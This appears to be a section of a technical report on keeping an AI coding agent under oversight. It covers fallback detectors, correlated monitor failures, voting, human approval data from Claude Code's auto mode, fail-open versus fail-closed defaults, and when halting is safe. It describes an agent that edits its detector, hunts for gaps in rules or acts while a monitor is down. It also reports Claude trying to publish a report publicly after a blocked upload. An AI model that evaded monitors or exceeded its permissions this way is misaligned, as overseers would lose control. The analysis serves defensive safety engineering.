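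Sha's requirement to protect the simple component applies fully to AI oversight. An agent that can edit the fallback detector, its logs or the switching rule can disable all three. In one of the 1995 prototypes, a group of three computers kept control even when an attacker had full administrative privileges on one of them. A company that lets its agent administer the machine that runs the detector has less protection than that prototype had.

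Two designs borrow the separation between an untrusted proposer and an independent check, but neither has the proof. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice on running industrial plants, uses a separate evaluator to decide whether each recommendation is admissible. It states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of a runtime-assurance system. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a gate between AI agents and changes to cloud infrastructure. The gate can enforce the approval procedure, but assurance that an approved change is sensible "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent". The coding company is in the same position, so it needs to know how far it can trust two imperfect safeguards together.

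### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Some pairs of safeguards do have a simple mathematical limit on joint failure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while channel B is simple enough that it may be *perfect*, meaning it would never fail at its critical task however long it ran. The idea came from Sizewell B, where the computerised protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and the simpler hardware system needs none.

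Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the system needs it, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

In their proof, Littlewood and Rushby first note that both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. They then assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design, so learning of it does not change the chance that A fails on a given occasion. A's failure and B's imperfection are therefore independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives the limit on the chance that both fail together.

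The result holds only if the occasions are a fair sample of real operation and the channels share almost nothing. It also treats p_A and p_B as known, but assessors have only beliefs about them. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for faults common to both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of what safety requires. The limit is then approximately C + p_A × p_B. With plausible values of one in 100,000 for *C*, one in 1,000 for p_A and one in 100 for p_B, the limit is two in 100,000. If p_A and p_B were both improved to one in 10,000, their product would be negligible, but *C* would keep the limit just over one in 100,000.

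This limit helps only if the detector might never miss, and the coding company knows that its action-only detector misses 30 actions in 100. p_B is therefore 1, and the limit equals the main monitor's own miss rate of 5% or 60%.

The company could get closer to Littlewood and Rushby's channel B by choosing a narrower task. A short access rule might block every attempt to delete customer records without a signed request. Suppose engineers are 99% sure the rule has no gaps. If the main monitor misses 60% of attempted deletions, the chance that an attempt gets past both is at most 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.6%.

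That calculation fails if the agent looks for gaps in the rule. An agent that found one would choose deletions that fit through it, and the main monitor might miss those more often than others, so the two detectors' failures would no longer be independent. Even if the main monitor missed all of them, the chance of a deletion getting past both would be at most 1%, because a rule without gaps stops every attempt. The main limitation is that few of the company's other hazards are as easy to define as deletion, so few can be covered by a rule like this.

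### Safeguards that fail together

Two detectors that are merely reliable can both miss the same case much more often than the product of their miss rates would predict. Littlewood and Rushby explain why using earlier models of software diversity. Some cases are harder than others, so a case that one detector misses is more likely to be hard, and the other detector is then more likely to miss it too.

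Suppose half of the agent's 100 harmful actions are obvious and both detectors catch all of those. Among the 50 subtle ones, the main monitor misses 10% and the action-only detector misses 60%. The overall miss rates are still 5% and 30%, and multiplying them predicts 1.5 joint misses. But all the joint misses come from the subtle group, where the expected number is 50 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 3. This is twice the predicted number, even though neither detector influences the other and they share no fault.

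Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program and following the majority, because they expected different programmers to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it. They then ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

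Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and some of these shared faults were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic.

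Knight and Leveson caution that they tested one small application, with programs of roughly 300 to 1,000 lines written by students, most of whom had little professional experience. They reject the assumption that versions fail independently, but they do not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. They accepted 48 programs, written in three languages using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. But by the same figures, independent programs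 would have averaged less than one failure per group, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the average number of failures by a factor of several hundred.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson did not blame their specification, which engineers had already corrected after an earlier experiment, but Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to ambiguous or especially hard parts of it. Either explanation would apply to the coding company. If it built both detectors from one list of harmful actions, neither would look for anything the list left out, and if both used language models trained on similar text, they might be poor at recognising the same attacks. Evidence from a wider range of programs is starting to appear. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and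 224 problems, and notes that earlier studies of AI-written code measured whether programs were correct or different from one another, but not whether they failed together.

### Running both detectors throughout

The company could run both detectors all the time and respond to an alarm from either. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 5% × 30% = 1.5% of harmful actions, or 1.5 a month, while the assumption about reasoning holds, and 60% × 30% = 18%, or 18 a month, when it fails.

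Independence between the two detectors is doubtful, but the company can calculate an upper limit on joint misses without assuming it. An action gets past both detectors only if each misses it, so joint misses can't exceed the smaller of the two separate miss figures. That limit is five when the safety assumption holds and 30 when it fails. The averages below assume a 10% chance that it fails.

| Arrangement | Misses if the assumption holds | Misses if it fails | Average |
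|---|---|---|---|
| Main monitor alone | 5 | 60 | 10.5 |
| Switch, with 80% of failures noticed at once | 5 | 36 | 8.1 |
| Both, with the greatest possible overlap | 5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Both, with independent misses | 1.5 | 18 | 3.2 |

Even in the worst case, running both detectors does as well as switching would if the company noticed every failure immediately. It also removes the need to switch in time, and a detector that runs every day is less likely to be broken when it is needed. The limit of 30 still depends on the action-only detector's catch rate, so the company has to keep testing that rate.

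A simple alarm kept in reserve can be suppressed when it is needed, as happened in a 2005 Airbus A340 incident that Littlewood and Rushby describe. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in control, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate, simpler device measured the fuel and generated a low-level warning. The crew never received it because the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the device should always be able to trigger the warning.

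Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers had silenced it to avoid false alarms, which are the main drawback of running both. The extra computing can be small. Yang and Wang's monitor for a simulated car used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the pedestrian detector needed. But suppose the company's action-only detector also flags 0.5% of harmless actions. If the false alarms are independent, the monthly total rises from about 5,000 (170 a day) to nearly 10,000 (330 a day). Staff who were barely keeping up before might stop answering in time, so guarding against one failed assumption could cause another to fail.

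A false alarm can also do direct harm if the response is automatic. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated the aircraft's rapid roll as faulty data and reset the electronics, as it was designed to do, because its designers had assumed that no real aircraft would roll that fast.

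One compromise is to run both detectors but have the simpler one alert staff only to its most suspicious cases while the main monitor is working. If the reasoning fails, the company lowers the simpler detector's alert threshold. This keeps the detector ready, but it brings back the need to notice the failure.

### Voting among three detectors

With a third detector, the company could send an alert only when at least two detectors flag an action. Suppose the third compares each action's effects with what the customer requested, misses 20 of every 100 harmful actions and, like the others, flags 0.5% of harmless ones. These figures are also fictional, and the table assumes that misses and false alarms are independent across detectors.

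| Rule for raising an alarm | Misses if the reasoning is informative | Misses if it is not | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main monitor alone | 5 | 60 | 5,000 |
| Any one of three | 0.3 | 3.6 | 14,900 |
| Two of three | 7.9 | 28.8 | 75 |
| Main monitor removed, either of the other two | 6 | 6 | 10,000 |
| Main monitor removed, both of the other two | 44 | 44 | 25 |

While all three detectors work, two-of-three voting looks excellent. It almost eliminates false alarms and misses only about three more harmful actions a month than the main monitor alone. The reduction in false alarms is the more fragile result, because if all three detectors reacted to the same unusual but harmless actions, voting would remove none of the 5,000 false alarms.

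When the reasoning fails and the company removes the main monitor, only two detectors remain, so a majority vote is no longer possible. The company can act when either detector raises an alarm, with six misses and 10,000 false alarms, or only when both do, with 44 misses and 25 false alarms. Requiring both is worse than leaving the discredited monitor in the vote, because even a 40% catch rate helps. If the monitor crashes and the voting program counts its missing vote as "harmless", the program automatically requires both remaining detectors to agree.

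Sha and colleagues' group of three computers can go through a similar change. One computer controls the machine, and the other two check whether it is keeping to agreed limits. If they vote it out, one of them takes over and the group continues as a pair. Neither computer in a pair can outvote the other, so designers have to decide in advance how the system should respond to a disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red when their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs controlling the wing's slats and flaps disconnected the system, because the crew had procedures for flying and landing without it. Both designs had a safe state to switch to when the programs disagreed. The coding company can similarly act on either detector's alarm if pausing a single action does little harm and someone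 can review it quickly.

### People as the fallback

Many automated systems hand over to a person when they get into difficulty. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that after a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. If it can't make progress, which Anthropic defines as three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user to approve actions.

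This rule triggers when the classifier blocks many actions, perhaps because the agent is misbehaving or the classifier is too strict. A classifier that has begun to miss dangerous actions blocks less, so it never triggers the rule. An outage is a separate problem.

Anthropic's own evidence raises doubts about how much protection manual approval provides. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

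The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

These figures also show how well people back up the classifier. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught six of them (5%). They caught 137 of the dangerous commands it blocked (nearly 15%). If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but people seem to have been worse at catching the commands that the classifier also missed, as the theory of hard cases predicts.

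The trial has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Each saw only one dangerous command, an obvious one. The trial did not measure how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. In a separate test with synthetic attacks designed to fool it, the classifier missed 12% before improvements and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as the miss rate in ordinary use.

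Real sessions show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Many users choose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they do.

This evidence is strong enough to rule out routine human approval as a fallback. If the coding company's staff had to approve every action and did no better than the testers, they would miss about 86 harmful actions in 100. The main monitor misses only 60 in 100 when the agent's reasoning is uninformative, so the company would do better to keep using that monitor even though it is broken.

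A person consulted after a block is in a different position, which the trial did not test. The request is much more likely to involve a harmful action. In the running example, about one flagged action in 54 is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all actions. The person can also see a pattern that a single prompt does not reveal. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A prompt to approve an upload might look ordinary, but someone who knew about the failed attempt and the block would have reason to ask where the report was going. The person may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as whether the report was confidential.

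Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to requests that are not routine. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans and prompts differ in other ways, however, and users may reject a plan because they dislike the design. A series of blocks could also make users less careful, if they get frustrated, decide that the classifier is unreasonable and approve whatever comes next. Once Claude Code has returned to manual approval, later requests are routine prompts again, with the weaknesses seen in the trial. A company could limit this by showing the reviewer the blocked actions together and returning to automatic review once the reviewer has decided on them.

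Air France Flight 447 shows that people also need reliable information when they take over. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' account of the causes. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings temporarily disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had already left the cockpit, and the two co-pilots in control made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The aircraft then stalled.

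The aircraft had several probes, but the same ice affected more than one of them. It also affected the fallback, because the crew had to take over when the airspeed readings became unreliable, and they needed airspeed to fly by hand. They had to work out what had failed while controlling an aircraft that had just become harder to fly. A qualified person at the controls is therefore not always a working fallback, though a single accident cannot show how often crews manage such a handover.

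The coding company's staff could face a slower version of the same problem. After months of reading the agent's explanations with each alarm, they would have to judge thousands of actions without relying on them, possibly while they still appeared on the screen. The company could prepare by having staff regularly handle alarms with the reasoning hidden, and by stating in the handover message which information to disregard. It could also plant harmful actions in the practice sessions to measure how many of those actions staff dismiss.

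## Restricting the system while assurance is weak

A company that doubts its detectors can also limit what its agent is able to do, so that each miss causes less damage. This suits a verdict of "unknown", when the company cannot yet tell whether its main monitor has failed.

### What each restriction costs

The common restrictions differ in what the company gives up and in the harm that remains possible.

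| Restriction | What the company gives up | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slower operation | Speed | Any harm that takes only one action |
| Human approval | Staff time | Whatever people approve by mistake |
| Read-only access | All work that changes something | Leaks of what the agent reads |
| Reversible actions only | Deleting, publishing and paying | Actions that people wrongly think they can undo |
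| A weaker model | Quality on difficult tasks | Anything the weaker model can still do |
| Fewer users | Revenue | Harm to the remaining users |

*Slower operation* gives people time to react. At two actions a minute instead of 23, the coding agent would take about six actions in the three minutes needed to notice a crashed monitor, rather than 70. It would also do less than a tenth as much work, and a single deletion would still take only seconds. Slowness can also be dangerous in some settings. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) notes that overcautious self-driving cars hesitate at junctions, which can lead to collisions with human drivers. The paper proposes handing control to a remote operator when the car's operating conditions or safety requirements no longer hold. In its example, the operator slows the car only while it passes a stopped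 vehicle on a motorway, then restores its full autonomy.

*Human approval* of every action takes a lot of staff time. At ten seconds each, a million approvals a month would occupy about 17 full-time staff, and the trial of Claude Code's testers suggests that they would miss most of the harmful actions. People also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands. Approval makes more sense for a few kinds of action, such as deletions, where each request is unusual enough to deserve attention.

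Restricting an agent to *read-only access* or *reversible actions* works only if those labels are accurate. An agent that can only read may still leak a password if it can fetch web pages, because a page's address can carry data. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files in its working folder without asking. Anthropic lists deleting those files among the actions this mode approves automatically, so an "edit" may not be reversible.

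The restriction also has to stay in force. If a Claude Code user tells the agent not to publish code until the user has reviewed it, the classifier will block attempts to do so. But the same documentation warns that this boundary can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. A permanent rule outside the conversation avoids this problem, though administrators can misconfigure such rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a prohibition added to one of the classifier's lists replaces the whole list unless a marker for the default rules is also included. An administrator trying to forbid one more action could therefore remove the built-in rules against deploying to production and overwriting shared code.

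### When fewer permissions do not mean less harm

Most of these restrictions assume that reducing a system's permissions reduces the harm it does. Suppose that 95 of the coding agent's 100 harmful actions are faulty changes that cost $1,000 each to repair, and the other five are wrongful deletions of customer records that cost $1 million each. If no safeguard stopped any of these actions, they would cost about $5.1 million a month.

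Now suppose the company becomes worried and withdraws every permission except deletion, because customers have a legal right to have their records deleted on request. The agent can no longer take 95 of its 100 harmful actions, but the potential harm has fallen by less than 2%, to $5 million. Withdrawing only the deletion permission would have removed 98% of the potential harm and let the agent keep doing most of its work.

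Restricting the agent could increase the harm it does. An agent that can no longer correct a faulty record may delete it instead. One extra wrongful deletion a month would bring the total harm to $6 million, which is more than the unrestricted agent could cause. Claude made a similar substitution when it tried to publish a report on a public site after an internal upload failed. Some permissions also prevent harm. If the company withdraws permission to make backups, for example, the agent can no longer protect the records it is about to change.

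The premise therefore holds only when the withdrawn permissions account for much of the potential harm, the agent cannot achieve the same effect in a worse way, and none of those permissions was needed to prevent harm. The company can check the first condition against its list of hazards. To check the second, it has to run the restricted agent on realistic tasks and see what the agent does when its usual route is blocked.

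### When the check itself is unavailable

A system *fails open* if it lets actions through when the check on them is unavailable, and *fails closed* if it blocks them. Many systems do one or the other though nobody chose which.

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. One of its services scores each request for signs that it comes from a bot, and website owners can block requests based on the score. The scoring model needs a list of features, which Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to all its machines. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this list with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The list usually had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

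Cloudflare was then moving customers between two versions of its proxy, the software that handles each request. The new version crashed on the faulty list and returned errors, so visitors could not reach the websites behind it. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that did not use the scores were unaffected, but those that used them to block bots also blocked many real visitors.

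The new proxy had failed closed, while the old one failed open or closed depending on how each website used the score. An AI monitor can fail open in the same way. If it crashes and the surrounding software records a suspicion score of zero, every later action looks harmless. A missing score needs its own value, just as an assumption monitor needs a verdict of "unknown".

Some other Cloudflare services also failed closed that day. Access, which controls who can open a company's internal applications, showed errors to people trying to sign in. None of them reached the applications, which is the right result for a login check. But most customers also could not log in to their Cloudflare dashboard, because its login page relied on a bot test that would not load. A check that fails closed can lock out the people who need to make repairs. Cloudflare has since built backup routes for its own engineers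 into 18 key services.

Two widely used AI products have opposite defaults, and both companies document them. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models with a filter that screens requests and answers for hate, violence and other harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has the same success code as a filtered one, so a developer who checks only that code will not notice the failure. The only sign is an error entry in the filter's part of the response, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to look for that entry. They can then withhold the answer, so that the application fails closed even though the filter fails open.

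Claude Code's auto mode fails closed for the actions its classifier reviews. If Anthropic's server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict it stops the agent's turn. The agent can still read files and make ordinary edits in the working folder, which do not need the classifier, so the result is close to an automatic switch to read-only access. Anthropic suggests continuing with read-only tasks until the classifier is available again.

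In auto mode, the classifier normally reviews a secondary agent's finished work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is reasonable because a report does no damage until somebody acts on it, and the main agent's next action still has to pass a separate review.

### Choosing between open and closed

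The right default depends on the harm an unchecked action can do and the harm of blocking a harmless one. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the cost of a harmful action and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing closed is better if:

q × H > (1 − q) × B

In the running example, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the average harmful action costs about $51,000. An unchecked action therefore does about $5 of harm on average. If blocking a harmless action costs $1 in lost work, the company should apparently block everything while the monitor is down.

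Treating each kind of action separately gives a better answer. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 deletions a month, including the five harmful ones. An unchecked deletion then causes $5,000 of harm on average, compared with about ten cents for any other unchecked action. The company should therefore block deletions and allow the other actions.

| Response to a one-hour outage of the monitor | Expected cost |
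|---|---|
| Let everything through | $7,100 |
| Block everything | $1,400 |
| Block only deletions | $130 |

Both harms can change during an outage. A short delay may do little harm, but after a day of blocked work, customers may miss deadlines and staff may look for workarounds. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including whether people had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services. If the coding company's staff start using an outside agent that nobody monitors, blocking has made the company less safe.

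Failing closed also turns small faults into interruptions. In earlier versions of Claude Code, an expired login token caused every request to the classifier to fail. Auto mode then denied every action it was supposed to check until the program refreshed the token. Anthropic fixed this by refreshing the token and retrying once, so auto mode still fails closed, but less often.

The chance of harm can also rise during an outage, especially if someone caused it. An attacker who knows that a check fails open has a reason to crash it, and an agent that notices the monitor is down could choose that moment to misbehave. In the example, if faulty changes became about ten times more common while the monitor was down, the company would do better to block ordinary changes too. But if a check fails closed, an attacker who can crash it can stop the company's work. The company should therefore keep the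 agent and outsiders away from the check, whichever default it chooses.

Systems often have better options than either default. Since the outages, Cloudflare's rule has been to keep using the last good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". If there is none, Cloudflare decides case by case whether reduced service is better than no service. A bot-scoring failure like the one in November would now leave the old feature list in place. If that list were missing, traffic would pass without scores, because letting some bots through for an hour is usually less harmful than taking websites offline.

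The coding company could do the same if an update to its monitor's rules turned out to be faulty, since it can still apply last week's rules to today's actions. It could not reuse last week's verdict on the agent's reasoning after the supplier replaced the model, because that verdict was about a different system. If the main monitor is down completely, the company can let through actions that the action-only detector clears. About one in 33,000 of those actions would be harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all actions.

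### Deadlines in nuclear plants

A default covers the first minutes of a failure. For longer failures, US nuclear plants have an unusually detailed scheme. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list *limiting conditions for operation*. Federal regulations (eCFR) define these as the lowest capability or performance of equipment needed for safe operation. If a reactor doesn't meet a condition, the operator must shut it down or follow the remedial action the specifications permit until the condition is met. At a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, the shutdown requirement applies only to the affected part.

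Many of the conditions concern backup equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that they generally require every redundant component of a safety system to be working, so that the plant can withstand the failure of any one of them. When one breaks, the plant may still run normally with its other safety equipment ready, but it has lost the assurance that it could cope with another failure. The specifications give the operator a set time to act, which limits how long the plant can run without that assurance.

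Emergency diesel generators, for example, power a reactor's safety equipment when the outside supply fails. Operators must test them at set intervals against set criteria. The specifications in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* require a shutdown within 12 hours if no generator is available, and allow longer if one still works.

No list can include every combination of failures, so a general rule called LCO 3.0.3 applies when an operator cannot complete the required action or the specifications provide none. From full power, the operator of a standard Westinghouse plant has seven hours to reach hot standby, in which the nuclear reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot. The operator must reach hot shutdown within 13 hours of the start and cold shutdown within 37. Reaching one stage early does not shorten the total time for the next. The operator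 can end the shutdown if the original condition is met again or if a permitted action still has time left. But the NRC counts the time for a permitted action from when the problem began, so starting and then cancelling a shutdown does not reset it.

The coding company's conditional certificate has no equivalent of LCO 3.0.3, only a general instruction to stop the agent or tighten its limits when neither guarantee applies. A table of deadlines could be more precise. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system should gain autonomy only when each part of its assurance has a measurable signal, a planned action and a named owner. The paper does not test this design. The table below takes its columns from that rule. Its signals are the verdicts defined earlier, and its actions and times are fictional.

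| Condition the company cannot confirm | Immediate restriction | Time to restore it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor is running and sees complete logs | Read-only work | 1 hour | Engineer on call |
| The work resembles the test | No tasks of the new type | No limit while the ban lasts | Testing lead |
| People answer alarms in time | Software holds every flagged action until someone reviews it | 8 hours | Shift manager |
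| The reasoning reflects what drives the actions | Both detectors run, and only reversible actions are allowed | 3 days | Testing lead |
| Any combination of these, or a missed deadline | No new tasks after 1 hour, current tasks finished or undone after 8, agent stopped after 12 | None | Head of engineering |

The company can work out the three-day limit from the number of extra misses it will accept. With both detectors running, at most 30 harmful actions a month get past them if the reasoning has failed, compared with five normally. That is up to 25 extra misses a month, or 2.5 in three days, and the ban on irreversible actions makes each one less harmful. If the company would accept only one extra miss, the limit should be little more than a day.

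The three-day allowance also needs an annual limit. Twelve separate three-day periods would add 30 misses a year, even if the company met every deadline. Counting from when the problem began, as the NRC does, prevents staff from gaining more time by declaring the problem solved on the third day and reporting it again on the fourth.

The new type of task has no deadline because the ban removes the risk completely. A deadline is useful when a restriction leaves some extra risk that builds up over time.

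The comparison with nuclear plants has limits. Operators can test a diesel generator by starting it, while the company's test of its agent's reasoning may still be inconclusive after three days or even three months. The plant's specifications are also legally binding, whereas a software company can rewrite its own when a deadline approaches, unless it gives that decision to someone who does not depend on the agent's output.

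### Precautionary safeguards at Anthropic

AI developers have also imposed restrictions because of doubt alone. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, which were meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to use for developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the need for these safeguards for earlier models. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them.

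In this report's terms, a verdict of "unknown" was enough to trigger the restriction. That makes sense when the possible harm is extreme and the restriction affects few legitimate users. Anthropic kept the model available and applied the new limits mainly to a narrow range of dangerous subjects, so most people could work as before.

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, sent some requests to a weaker model instead. A user whose request went to the weaker model by mistake still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This lowers *B*, the loss from blocking something harmless, so a developer can justify diverting more of the doubtful requests than it could justify refusing.

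The mistakes still matter because, when dangerous requests are rare, most of the diverted requests may be harmless, like most of the coding company's alarms. Diverting requests also improves safety only if the weaker model can't give the same dangerous answers. If it can, diverting them only makes the service worse.

For the coding company, moving to a weaker model would also return the assumption about reasoning to "unknown", unless the company has tested that model too. The previous version is a good candidate if its test results are recent and its supplier still offers it. A model the company has never used could be less predictable as well as less capable.

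### The objection that precaution never ends

One objection to restricting a system on suspicion is that the restriction may last forever, because nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A better test might still find it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not reached the relevant threshold, but it set no deadline for deciding.

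A second objection is that these measures are often untested. A company may know that it has restricted its agent without knowing whether the restriction prevents any harm, or whether it will work when needed. The second problem occurred at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its first outage. Engineers followed the standard procedure and used an emergency switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch successfully several times, but never on the type of rule involved. The switch exposed an old programming error, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for around 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

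Measuring how much harm a restriction prevents can be just as difficult. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack several Claude models with malicious instructions hidden in content that the models would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the models running auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off. The result is not strong evidence for auto mode because there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

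The best reply to the second objection is that companies can test restrictions before they need them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with examples Anthropic had never seen, both before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Practice helps with the emergency controls too. In April 2026, more than 200 people at Cloudflare took part in a drill on its backup access routes.

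The first objection is harder to answer, because some doubts are permanent. In that case, the developer can stop treating the restriction as temporary and justify it as part of normal operation, including the burden on legitimate users. It can also set a date for reviewing the evidence, even if it cannot promise to lift the restriction then. How much the delay matters depends on what the restriction still allows. The coding company could ban a new type of task for years and lose only the income from that work. If it spent those years running both detectors without finding out whether the agent's reasoning was informative, it could miss up to 25 more harmful actions every month than its customers expected.

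## When halting is safe and when it is not

If the coding company can't tell whether its monitor works, it can halt the agent to keep it from deleting anything. Halting seems to need less evidence than any other response. But it also leaves everything the agent was working on in its current state, which may be more harmful than anything the agent was likely to do next.

### Safe states, fail-safe and fail-operational systems

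A *safe state* has to be one that the system can remain in as well as reach, which implies a length of time. A train at a red signal can stand there all night, but an aircraft circling an airport is safe only while it has fuel. A state is safe enough to wait in if:

time the state stays safe > time until someone can take over

A system is *fail-safe* if a failure puts it into a safe state or leaves it in one. On an old mechanical railway signal, a cable holds the arm up to let trains pass, and if the cable breaks, gravity returns the arm to "stop". A system is fail-safe only for particular failures, and this design doesn't help if the arm rusts in the raised position. A system is *fail-operational* if it keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

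Fail-safe is also different from fail-closed. An electronic lock that stays locked during a power cut fails closed, which keeps burglars out, but it isn't fail-safe because it could trap people inside during a fire.

Researchers in distributed computing, where several computers work together over a network, draw a related distinction between safety and liveness properties. A *safety property* requires that something bad, such as losing a customer's order, never happens. A *liveness property* requires that something good, such as every customer getting an answer, eventually happens. A safety violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterwards, but a liveness violation has no such moment, so the coding company needed a deadline before it could count unanswered alarms.

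Halting protects safety by giving up liveness, which works well as long as waiting is harmless. But a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A car stopped in a junction can still meet the requirement that it eventually leave, but if it stays stopped it will violate a requirement to leave within two minutes. Halting is dangerous when the situation contains a deadline like this, and often nobody has written the deadline down.

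### The argument for stopping

"When in doubt, stop" has a lot in its favour. A stopped system takes no further harmful actions, the operator doesn't need to diagnose the fault first, and lost work is usually easier to replace than lost data or lives. Whether a needless stop costs too much is a separate matter. For the stop itself to be safe, four things have to be true:

1. A safe state exists.
2. The system can reach it from where it is.
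3. It can get there before the harm occurs.
4. The stopping mechanism does not depend on whatever has failed.

### Does a safe state exist? Entering lunar orbit

Most uncrewed spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they switch off everything inessential, keep their batteries charged and wait for instructions. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's design guide *Fault Protection* (1995) calls for a safe state that typically lasts two weeks, to give engineers on the ground time to respond. NASA's software handbook adds that a spacecraft must still be able to deal with faults while it waits, since an operator's mistake may have put it into safe mode.

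The JPL guide reverses these priorities for critical events, such as entering orbit. The spacecraft must then complete the event, "with spacecraft safety having lower priority". *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* describes such events as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals, and as especially important before an irreversible step.

On 6 October 2013, NASA's LADEE spacecraft, which studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust, had to fire its engine for about four minutes so that the Moon's gravity could capture it. *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, by Cannon, Berg and colleagues, describes what a delay would have done. With a five-minute delay, the mission could still have met most of its scientific objectives. With a 15-minute delay, it could have met only the minimum, and with a delay of more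 than 20 minutes, it would not have been worth flying. Safe mode would have protected the hardware, but it would also have turned the spacecraft away from the direction it needed for the burn, which could have ended the mission.

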